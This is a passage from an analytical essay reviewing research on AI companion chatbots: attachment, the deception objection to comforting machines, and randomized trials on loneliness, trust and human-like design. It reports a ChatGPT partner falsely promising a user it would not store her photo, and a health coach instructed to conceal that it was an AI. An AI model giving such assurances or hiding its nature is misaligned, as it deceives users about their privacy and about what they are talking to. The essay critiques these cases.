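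Freeman's full title mentions a house cat, "comforting and small", and a bodyguard, "big and intimidating". Only the bodyguard has to be visible to other people. A cat could comfort its owner even if only she saw it, and a private voice could tell her how to report someone. But a bodyguard deters a harasser only if he notices it and expects it to act, such as by recording him or having him removed. Its value therefore depends largely on his beliefs rather than hers, though he doesn't have to believe that it cares about her.

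These companions were also imagined, and it is easy to overestimate how well they would deter harassment. A harasser may provoke a virtual bodyguard for fun. Zhang and colleagues describe people grabbing disabled users' virtual canes, so a guide dog in a red harness could be grabbed too. A companion that detects harassment also reduces privacy, because it has to watch and listen to everyone around it. Freeman's participants wanted to keep control of their companions and worried that the companions could themselves become tools for surveillance or harassment. In *Novel Opportunities and Emerging Risks of Social VR for Online Interactions*, a talk that covers the same study, Freeman adds that such companions should build support and trust among users and not replace their human connections.

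Zhang and colleagues found another reason why some people might not want a bodyguard. They designed protective features with 11 disabled social VR users, some of whom cared more about their social image than their safety and preferred less confrontational measures so that they would seem sociable. A large escort would protect them from harassers but would also put off other people. The blind participants who disliked being seen with a guide had a similar concern, but they worried about revealing their disability. A companion that is a cat by default and a bodyguard on request might suit more people than choosing one form for them. Comparing visible and invisible versions of the same protector in a public virtual world would show whether seeing it deters anyone.

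### "Intellectually I know she is an AI"

The protective companion can work without its user feeling anything for it, but most companion users do feel something, and many say they know it is an AI. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*, a news report on a study of Replika users, quotes a man of 62 who calls the emotional connection real "even though intellectually I know she is an AI". In *Beyond Human Bonds*, Nikolajczyk, Dogruel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users, who described the chatbot as supportive and nonjudgmental. Their relationships with it deepened in stages, much as human ones do, and telling it personal things played a large part. But the users often benefited emotionally without expecting a mutual exchange, and they acknowledged faults such as its poor memory without giving up on it.

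Of the 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed, 16 began out of curiosity and only one set out to date an AI. The saleswoman had asked for workout advice, and a former government employee had wanted help with a legal case. People also approach AI guides for practical purposes, and a developer can't assume that the relationship will stay practical. The interviews don't show how often such relationships develop, because the researchers looked only for people who had formed one.

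People can know that an AI companion is a product and still be attached to it, which is clearest when something goes wrong. A young Chinese woman learned that the person who had created her AI partner's character had sold it. She knew she was losing him because he was a product with an owner, and she still wrote a farewell story to give him "a proper goodbye".

An American truck driver in the same study has a human girlfriend and an AI girlfriend, whom the researchers call Alice and Sunny. He spent Valentine's Day under the stars with Sunny, with a telescope connected to his phone so that she "could see" what he saw. Unlike the scenes in the edited photographs, this is something he says he did, and it required neither glasses nor a body for Sunny. Alice was jealous, and the couple agreed that he would stop buying Sunny gifts and taking her on dates. Yet as a moderator of an AI companion forum,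 he sends people who believe in AI sentience elsewhere, and he said he couldn't imagine enjoying spending money on a gift chosen by "an imaginary friend".

Others treated the partner more like an independent being. Two people took part in Ma and colleagues' study because their AI partners had encouraged them to. Some of those who considered joining asked their partners first, and several then declined. This is stronger evidence than affectionate language, because the chatbot's answer changed what they did, but it doesn't prove that they believed it had a mind. People also make smaller decisions by horoscope or coin toss, and someone may follow a partner's advice because it fits the story they are acting out together. The interviewees were also volunteers, who may have left out whatever embarrassed them.

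### The deception objection

The best-known argument against companions of this kind is older than the chatbots. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered robot pets such as Sony's AIBO, which their promoters recommended for lonely older people. He argued that the most important benefits of such pets depend on mistaking the robot for a real animal, consciously or unconsciously.

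1. The user gains the main benefits only if she believes, at some level, that the companion cares about her.
2. The companion does not care about her.
3. It is wrong to encourage people to believe something false in order to comfort them or sell to them.
4. So it is wrong to design and sell companions that work in this way.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The second premise is hard to dispute for a robot dog built in 2002. Whether a language model could have experiences is more controversial, but its loving words are poor evidence that it cares, because the same model will write them for any character a user sets up. Several of Ma and colleagues' participants had more than one such character.

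The third premise is stronger than Sparrow's reason for it may suggest. He held that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that they violate it when they give in to sentimental illusions. He called this duty weak, and it seems to matter little compared with an old man's only comfort. But most people who would forgive the old man for his illusion would still blame a salesman for creating it. A company that sells false beliefs wrongs its customers even if they have no duty to themselves to avoid those beliefs.

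The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and the interviews count against that premise in two ways. Many users report comfort while denying that anyone is there, and some are comforted because nobody is. One of Ma and colleagues' participants felt safe with an AI because people take screenshots of private chats and gossip about them. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) quotes an autistic user who tends to overshare and feels safer doing so with an AI because people would judge. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and found that both human-like and non-human-like qualities attracted them. Users who value a listener that cannot think badly of them benefit from a true belief about the AI.

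Sparrow could reply that the mistake is unconscious, so users' accounts of their beliefs cannot show whether they are making it. That may be true, but it makes the premise difficult to test. It also leaves out Nass and Moon's explanation that people respond socially to machines out of habit, which is neither a false belief nor the result of deception. A vivid reminder that the companion feels nothing could help distinguish the two explanations. It should remove much of the comfort if a hidden belief produces it, whereas users should mostly carry on as before if the comfort comes from habit or imagination.

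Raffaele Rodogno's *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016) offers another explanation of how people can have real feelings toward robot pets without false beliefs. It argues that these feelings can be like those of readers who weep for Anna Karenina although they know she never lived. Philosophers have long found such weeping puzzling, because pity seems to require a belief that someone is suffering. Some answer that vividly imagining Anna's suffering is enough to cause real pity. Others say that the reader is playing a game of make-believe and that the reader's feelings are part of the game. Neither answer requires the reader to believe that Anna exists. Rodogno concludes that feelings toward robot pets need not involve the sentimentality that Sparrow condemned, and he questions whether sentimentality would be so bad if they did.

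The three men who feared that a body would limit their imagination fit this account well, as does the role-play with the dog guide. It would be odd for the men to worry about breaking a fantasy if they believed it was real. But unlike a novel, an AI companion can answer a user's questions, adapt to her moods and ask for her photograph. Make-believe can explain why she feels love or grief, but not why she would act on what the character tells her.

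### Someone who knows, someone who forgets and someone who is confused

If the truck driver's account of himself is accurate, he knows that Sunny is fictional. Sparrow's first premise is then false for him, and the argument gives no reason to object to Sunny. Rodogno's account explains how he can enjoy an evening with an imaginary friend, but the evening can still do harm. Alice was jealous because he had spent Valentine's Day with someone else, not because he had a false belief, and she lost that time with him even though Sunny is fictional.

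Someone who forgets is harder to classify. A reader absorbed in a novel also forgets the page in front of her, though if asked she would say at once that the characters are invented. This kind of forgetting is part of enjoying fiction, and Rodogno's account allows for it. It becomes a problem when someone makes a real decision before she remembers. One young woman in Ma and colleagues' study wanted to send her ChatGPT partner a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. It told her, "You don't need to worry, I won't store it", and she sent the picture. The model could not make that promise for the company that ran it. She seems to have believed what it said about her data, even if she never believed that it loved her.

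Her case shows that the deception objection is too narrow an account of the harm. Ma and colleagues point out that users confide in an AI partner they trust, and that the platform collects what they confide through it. Users are right to believe that the machine will not gossip, but anyone with access to its records might. A user can know that nobody loves her and still be deceived about how private her conversations are.

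If the man who expected a body to remove the reminder is right, people would forget more often once companions stood in the room. None of the headset experiments showed this. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the stakes rise, the companion should act like a cautious assistant instead of a partner, for instance by stepping back and changing its tone. This seems better than constant warnings, because it interrupts the fiction only when the user is about to rely on it. It would have helped the woman with the photo only if the assistant had told her the truth about storage.

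The make-believe reply fails for a user who is confused. Suppose a woman with dementia takes the figure in her living room for her sister. She isn't pretending, so the comparison with readers of novels doesn't apply to her. Sparrow's other premises may hold, but a duty to see the world accurately means little for someone who can no longer meet it. The responsibility lies with whoever sold the companion or switched it on. They might still have a defence, since telling her every morning that her sister is dead could be crueller than the illusion. But that would justify deceiving her only in her own interest, so it would not cover a company that did it to keep a subscription.

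Outsiders often cannot tell which of the three a user is. The saleswoman with the rings cried and confessed to her AI partner because she had posted intimate conversations online without asking his permission. She may believe that she wronged someone, or she may be taking a long story seriously, as people do when they keep promises made in a game. She spent real money on the rings, which suggests more than a passing interest, but hobbyists also spend money on costumes. An interview about privacy cannot establish which explanation is right, and she might not be able to say either.

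Companies sell the same companion to all of these people. Lim and colleagues' health coach was instructed to hide that it was an AI, which did little harm to volunteers who already knew. But a confused user who asked the coach whether it was real would get no help. A companion can answer that question truthfully without spoiling the story for anyone who didn't ask.

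## Three weeks with Replika: does seeing a chatbot as human-like change people's social lives?

The people who imagined their companions in the kitchen or the car had all chosen to have one. Interviews with them can't show whether a companion changes someone's social life, because people who look for an AI companion may have had more or less human company than others to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who talks to a companion.

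### Ten minutes a day

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) studied 183 adults aged 18 to 72, recruited online. One group chatted with Replika by text for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The other spent the same time on *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof and earned $110 plus bonuses for regular use. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week, so a typical chatbot user spent at least three hours with Replika.

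Twenty-eight people dropped out, 12 of them from the chatbot group, leaving 78 chatbot users and 77 game players in the analysis. The dropouts were few and split fairly evenly between the groups, so they probably didn't distort the comparison much.

Everyone filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. One scale measured loneliness with statements such as "There is no one I can turn to", and another measured social health, covering friendships, support and belonging. A three-item scale measured the wish for company at that moment ("I want or need company right now"). From day 7, participants also rated how human-like the chatbot or the games were, and how much they had harmed or helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends.

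The human-likeness scale included direct questions about minds, which the headset questionnaires mostly lacked. Among its 22 items were whether Replika could feel love or pain and whether it was conscious. But other items were whether Replika could "remember", which some software can do, and whether it seemed "lively" or "responsive", which is partly a compliment. Someone could therefore give Replika a high score without believing it had a mind.

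### Little change in three weeks

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their social lives. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was only likely to detect differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm. It is still decent evidence that a few minutes a day with a companion chatbot doesn't quickly make people much more isolated.

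The study is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion. Its participants were paid to talk to Replika, and the researchers asked them not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying, which probably made their conversations shallower than those of people who confide in it. The games may not have been entirely neutral either, since many people compare Wordle scores with friends.

The groups did differ in their wish for company. On a scale from 1 to 5, chatbot users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, against 1.46 and 1.49 for the game players. There was no significant difference on day 1 or day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, but the three items don't distinguish human company from a chatbot's. Someone who wanted "someone to talk to" might have been happy with Replika. If the effect is real, the chats may have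 prompted people to ring a friend, which would be good, or left them unsatisfied, which would be bad. The effect could also be a fluke, because the study compared five scales at three or four points each, and with that many comparisons some differences can appear by chance.

The researchers also divided the chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31, who were lonelier and had more mental health problems and lower self-esteem, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group did not report larger social effects, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

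Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the chatbot users had kept talking to Replika after the trial, and six still did at the time of the survey. Among the game players, 40 had kept playing and 26 still did. Clearly, most people who had been randomly assigned to use Replika were able to stop. Longer trials have measured dependence more directly.

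### Wanting company and being lonely

Guingrich and Graziano argue that people who want company see the chatbot as more human-like, which makes the chats affect their social lives more. They argue that the averages don't show these effects.

The first link has reasonable support. People who wanted company more on day 1, before anyone knew which task they would get, later tended to find Replika more human-like. The correlation was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among game players it was only 0.07. Loneliness on day 1 did not predict the attribution of human-like qualities in either group (the correlation was 0.03 for the chatbot group).

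That fits poorly with a popular reading of the three-factor theory, in which lonely people see machines as more human-like. The reading goes back to Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. They found that chronically lonely people ascribed more human traits to gadgets, and that making people feel lonely led them to see pets as more human-like and to believe more in supernatural beings. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) replicated the link with loneliness among 178 people and found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship weakened their tendency to anthropomorphize.

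A much larger replication found weak or no support for the link. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, surveyed 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, the editorial summary of that work, adds that later attempts to induce loneliness also had mixed results. One reviewer worried that participants had given the gadgets very low scores for human-likeness, which would leave little variation for loneliness to explain.

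That objection has less force in the three-week trial, because Replika talks back, yet the trial still found no link. With 78 people, a weak correlation of up to about 0.25 remains possible. Other work points the opposite way. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) reports three studies by Jianning Dang and Li Liu in which feeling connected to others made people attribute more human traits to robots, though participants only imagined the robots from pictures, descriptions or a short video.

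Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness scales measure the wrong thing. A person can lack company for so long that she distrusts people and stops looking for it, and then she has no particular reason to look for it in a chatbot. Some other findings fit this suggestion. Bartz and colleagues found that attachment anxiety, an intense desire for closeness and fear of abandonment, predicted attribution better than loneliness did. In *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, people who saw their AI tool as more human-like also reported a stronger need to belong. Wanting closeness therefore seems to predict attribution better than loneliness does, although these findings are all correlations and the three-item scale in the Replika trial was new.

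General attitudes to AI may matter as much as the wish for company. The researchers used a cautious statistical method to select among 29 traits. The wish for company was selected, but its coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for positive personal feelings about AI. The wish had much more weight in another model, but that model used 20 predictors for 78 people, so it could easily have fit noise.

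Loneliness may still affect how accompanied people feel. Tian and Qiu (2026), in *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, showed 270 Chinese students a mock language app whose crown-shaped character either had a cheerful face and moving limbs or did not. Another 224 read messages from an assistant that was either enthusiastic or impersonal. In both experiments, the human-like version raised social presence more among lonelier students. The students saw only one mock interface, and the researchers could not randomise loneliness. But the result is compatible with the failed replication, because someone can get more comfort from a cheerful character without thinking it any more human.

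### Why the second link is weaker

The evidence for the second link, from attribution to social effects, comes from a mediation analysis. Researchers use this method to test whether two things could be related through a third.

1. The estimated strength of the link between the wish for company and attribution was 0.54.
2. The link between attribution and the size of the reported social effect, holding the wish constant, was 0.30.
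3. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.33.
4. The direct link between the wish and the social effect was 0.13, which could be due to chance. The total is 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.29, so a little over half of it runs through attribution.

The arithmetic is fine, but it depends on the assumption that attribution causes the social effects, which the trial didn't test. The researchers randomly assigned who talked to Replika, but did not assign who saw it as human-like. Among the 78 chatbot users, those who saw it as more human-like may have differed from the rest in many other ways. For example, someone enthusiastic about AI might rate Replika as both more human-like and more helpful simply because they like it.

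Changes in people's social lives could also affect how human-like they find the chatbot. If Replika's advice helps a man make up with his sister, for example, he may then see it as a more understanding being. The surveys can't rule this out, because people rated human-likeness and social effects at the same times. The wish for company came first, but the researchers didn't assign that at random either.

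Some players ascribed a bit of a mind to the word games, and among them the second link was just as strong, at 0.31. Seeing a mind in a word game seems unlikely to change how someone gets on with her family. More likely, people who give generous ratings on one question also give them on the next. Guingrich and Graziano correctly point out that the whole chain appears only in the chatbot group, but the difference comes from the first link.

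One result does set Replika apart. By day 21, the correlation between attribution and how helpful people said the task had been was 0.71 for the chatbot and 0.16 for the games, a gap too large to put down to chance. The paper's closing worry that this pathway "may be cause for concern" therefore looks odd, since people who saw Replika as more human-like mostly reported that it had helped their relationships. They could be wrong about that. Their scores on the social health scale were no better or worse than anyone else's, although the researchers compared average scores rather than how much each person's score had changed.

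The existing data could make the backwards explanation a little less likely if attribution on day 7 predicted social effects on day 21 among people who had reported the same level of effects on day 7. Reports from friends and relatives would help too. But the best way to find out what attribution does is to vary it by giving people chatbots that differ in how human they seem.

### Making a chatbot more human-like in six countries

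In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was an AI, and its instructions stopped it from pretending to be human. Even so, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as "conscious".

The second figure is less startling given what people said when the researchers asked them to describe, in their own words, what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More common answers were how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Apparently, many people who haven't thought about whether a chatbot is conscious will still tick "conscious" when a survey offers it, which is another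 reason to be careful with questionnaires about belief.

People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave higher human-likeness ratings than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.98 versus 3.29 out of 5).

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They randomly varied the chatbot's design and, separately, how it engaged with the user. The human-like design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, while the plain design had a robot emoji and quick, neutral replies. The chatbot was either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

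The version with both human-like features scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point human-likeness item than the version with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2. Designers can therefore make a chatbot seem more human-like, but these features did not clearly change ratings of consciousness, intelligence or competence. According to the paper's summary, attribution rose reliably in all the countries, but in the separate results for each country, the version with both features had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

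To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money. Participants could send any number of points to the chatbot, which received triple that amount and decided how much to return. They sent practically the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could rule out an average difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly overall either.

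This is strong evidence about the game, but the game captures only one kind of trust, which is different from believing a chatbot's directions to the nearest pharmacy. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to be wary of it however friendly it seems.

Engagement did increase, with people sending 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most human-like version. Seeing the chatbot as human-like may have had little to do with this, because the warm chatbot asked follow-up questions, which people usually answer.

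The averages also hide opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, human-like design made people more engaged, more willing to use the chatbot again and more inclined to see it as a friend, and they reported more trust. In Japan, people who got the human-like design with the factual manner were less willing to use it again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan know human-like machines well and notice when one seems inauthentic. Alternatively, the human face and slang may have led people to expect warmth that the factual replies lacked.

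Neither explanation has been tested, and the country results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons give 108 estimates, and about five would look significant by chance. The Brazilian results are more convincing than an isolated finding because several measures changed together, but those measures overlap. The researchers had also planned to register their analysis in advance, but the upload failed.

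Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, three of whom work for Google, conclude that rules on human-like AI should depend on culture and context instead of restricting it everywhere. Chats about food are weak evidence for that. They show that human-like design doesn't necessarily raise trust in a casual conversation, but not how it affects a frightened person asking about a lump in her breast.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

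The multi-country experiment changed many cues at once, whereas *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied specific traits. The 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding their point of view). Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every second exchange.

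| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 | +0.41 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect | +0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.24 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on human-likeness. Affective empathy had a smaller effect, raising human-likeness without clearly affecting trust. A chatbot can therefore become more trusted without seeming more human, or vice versa. Warmth and cognitive empathy, however, raised both.

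Most of these gains came from the step between minimal and medium. Raising competence from minimal to medium added 1.97 points of trust, while the next step added only 0.34. The experiment is more useful for showing that people distrust an inept chatbot than for comparing two good ones. This may also explain why warmth raised trust here but not in the six countries. Extra warmth above the medium level made no clear difference to trust, and the factual version of GPT-4o was probably never as cold as a chatbot instructed to show minimal warmth. People in Los Angeles could also compare many versions, which makes differences stand out, and they rated trust on a single question with no money at stake.

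Kadambi and colleagues write that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human. Their analysis doesn't support this, because the effect of warmth on human-likeness did not depend significantly on competence.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or their relationships. People given one of the last two topics, which were personal, found the chatbot more human-like, at 4.09 against 3.32 in the warmth and competence group, but did not trust it significantly more. Someone who tells Replika about her day may come to see it as human-like partly because the topic is personal.

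### Does human-like mean trusted and influential?

Both experiments show that design can make a chatbot seem more human. This is the best-supported step in an argument that companies and their critics often accept, that a more human-like chatbot will win more trust and so have more influence. The step to trust doesn't hold in general, because it depends on which human trait the designer adds. Competence increases trust the most, though it hardly makes the chatbot seem human.

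None of these studies measured influence properly. The Replika trial relied on people's own reports of how the chats had affected them, and the two design experiments did not check whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice. A chatbot might not need much trust to influence people. If it keeps them talking, it has more chances to affect them, and engagement is what rose in the six countries.

Longer use could also change the results. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that we can learn little from a single session about chatbots with a memory, because by the five-hundredth conversation the user is responding to something her earlier conversations have shaped. On that view, a four-minute chat about food is almost no exposure. An experiment that randomly gave people a warmer or plainer companion for several months and measured how often they saw their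 friends would address both problems.

All three studies also used chatbots that participants typed to on a screen, with no body in a space they shared. A voice at the user's side might strengthen the link between attribution and trust, or the user might judge a guide mainly by whether it gets her to the fountain. If the text results do apply to embodied guides, Giddy's jokes as a dog are less of a worry than they seem. The greater risk would be a guide that sounds competent when it is wrong, which could happen even with a formal robot that doesn't seem human.

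## Loneliness and dependence, from one conversation to twelve months

In the three-week Replika trial, people who chatted every day ended up about as lonely as people who played word games. The trial could have missed relief that fades within hours, or harm that takes months to build up. Other researchers have measured loneliness over periods from fifteen minutes to a year, mostly among people who typed to a chatbot with no body. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from when they asked people how lonely they felt.

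### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first checked whether lonely people use companion apps. On Cleverbot, one of the oldest such apps, users openly said they were lonely in about 5% of some 3,200 conversations, and these conversations lasted nearly twice as long as the others. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Many of the reviewers said the app helped, but people it didn't help may have deleted it without writing a review.

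The researchers then ran an experiment in which online workers did one of five things for fifteen minutes. Some talked to Jessie, a chatty companion that ran on a version of GPT-3, and others talked to another worker. A third group talked to Jessie but was told that she was human. The rest watched YouTube or sat alone without a device. Before and after, everyone rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale.

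| How people spent fifteen minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another worker | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a chatbot relieves loneliness about as well as another person does, and better than YouTube. The comparison with another person is fair for the person in the study, a stranger on a website for odd jobs, but a friend might have done much better. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, but the published test results imply a margin of error of almost five points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. Sitting alone for fifteen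 minutes made people lonelier, so almost any activity would look good by comparison.

The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a confusingly worded check question. Including those people did not change the direction of the results. The second row of the table is the hardest to interpret because the researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed that Jessie was human, and these people may have been more trusting or more eager for company than the rest.

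### Feeling heard

A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing because everyone talked to the same language model, GPT-4, and only its instructions and presentation differed. One version was Jessie, now caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant that stuck to the task and offered no emotional responses. The third refused every request except unit conversion, simple arithmetic and grammar correction. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by half a point with the third version.

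De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to feeling heard, the sense that the other party receives what one says with attention, empathy and respect. People rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes" and how competently the chatbot ran the conversation. The researchers estimated how much of Jessie's advantage over the assistant each rating accounted for.

1. Jessie scored 45.8 points higher than the assistant for feeling heard. Each of those points went with about 0.13 points of extra relief, which makes about 6.1 points.
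2. Jessie scored 13.3 points higher for competence. Each of those points went with about 0.09 points of extra relief, which makes about 1.2 points.
3. Together the two more than cover the 6.6 points by which Jessie outdid the assistant, and feeling heard accounts for most of it.

The paper gives the competence figure as 2.7 for the comparison with the assistant and 1.2 for the comparison with the unit converter. The two numbers were probably swapped, since Jessie's lead in competence over the unit converter was more than twice her lead over the assistant. With the correction, feeling heard matters about five times as much as competence in the comparison with the assistant, so the error made the researchers' case look weaker.

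However, people rated the chatbot and their loneliness in the same sitting, and someone who feels better for any reason may remember the chatbot as a better listener. The experiment does establish that a caring manner relieved loneliness about four times as much as a businesslike one. The effect also doesn't depend on asking people about loneliness beforehand, which could put the idea in their heads. In a final experiment, the researchers asked only afterwards, and people who had talked to Jessie were 11 points less lonely than people who had talked to the unit converter.

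Epley, one of the psychologists behind the three-factor theory, is more sceptical. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the "sense of being known by another person". That need not contradict the ratings of Jessie. People can feel heard during a conversation because of how the other party responds. Being known lasts longer, because somebody remembers what they said and may later ask about, for example, a job interview they mentioned.

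### A week of daily relief

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 314 people to talk to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day for a week. This Jessie could remember earlier conversations. On average, people were 5.9 points less lonely after a chat than before it. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller but steady for the rest of the week.

The relief didn't build up over the week either. If it had, people would have arrived a little less lonely each day and improved faster than people without a chatbot. Loneliness did decline over the week, but at least as fast among 362 people who never talked to Jessie and only filled in a daily survey. Their ratings fell by about 1.4 points a day, or eight to nine points over the week, which is more than the relief from a typical chat. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. People may also give milder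 answers when they see the same questions for the seventh time.

De Freitas (2026) calls this "acute rather than durable relief" in a later paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Reliable short-term relief is still useful, but a company that advertises a cure for loneliness needs evidence that the relief lasts.

### Two weeks with Sam or a stranger

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, looked for that lasting effect among 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. For two weeks, some students texted every day with a randomly chosen first-year student. Others texted with Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and show care. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

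404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who wrote a sentence in a journal. Sam improved students' mood straight after a chat, as Jessie had, but after two weeks of chats, Sam had reduced loneliness on day 15 no more than journaling had.

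Sam's failure counts against the idea that feeling heard is what matters. The researchers found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the human partners', so if receiving empathy were enough, Sam should have eased loneliness more than they did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports Li's explanation that students could give something back to a person but not to a chatbot. Consistent with this, students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to each other.

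A more ordinary explanation is that some of the students who texted each other may have felt less lonely because they had begun to make a friend, who could save them a seat in a lecture or invite them to a party. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the human pairs swapped contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Researchers could separate the explanations by pairing students at distant universities who knew that they would never meet. If caring for someone reduces loneliness, these students should feel less lonely too.

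De Freitas raises the face-to-face meeting as an objection, and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered anything from one day to the next. Both points are reasonable, but the trial tested a realistic choice, because a university that wants to help new students could buy them a chatbot or introduce them to each other. The results are less informative about people who have nobody to be introduced to. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, and Elizabeth Dunn, the psychologist who supervised the work, told UBC that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

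### Four weeks with ChatGPT, by text and by voice

Jessie and Sam only typed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, tested whether a voice makes a difference. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. The researchers also assigned them to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations on any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use (use that causes a person trouble).

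Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. 404 Media quotes an earlier account of the results in which some kinds of chatbot "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but the current abstract omits that claim. If participants were split equally among the three modes, about 327 people used each, enough to detect an average difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The trial may therefore have missed a small effect of an engaging voice, but a large one is unlikely. This is some of the best evidence against the common assumption among designers that a warm voice creates attachment.

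The finding that made headlines was that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and socialised less. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but each person decided how much to talk beyond that, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. Something else could also have caused both. Losing a job, for example, could leave someone with more time to use the chatbot and fewer colleagues to see.

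De Freitas points out that the trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. So it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT is better or worse for people than four weeks without it, only that the versions it compared had similar effects on average.

### Turning up the warmth inside the model

The MIT trial changed how the chatbot sounded. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged friendship, by adjusting the model's internal activations instead of giving it written instructions.

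A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms step by step before it picks the next word. Kirk and colleagues trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, that points from cold and formal replies toward replies that seek a relationship. Replies of the second kind include jokes, professed feelings, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. While the model was working, the researchers added a multiple of this vector to its internal numbers. If *h* is the model's usual list and *v* the steering vector, the altered list is

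*h′ = h + λv*

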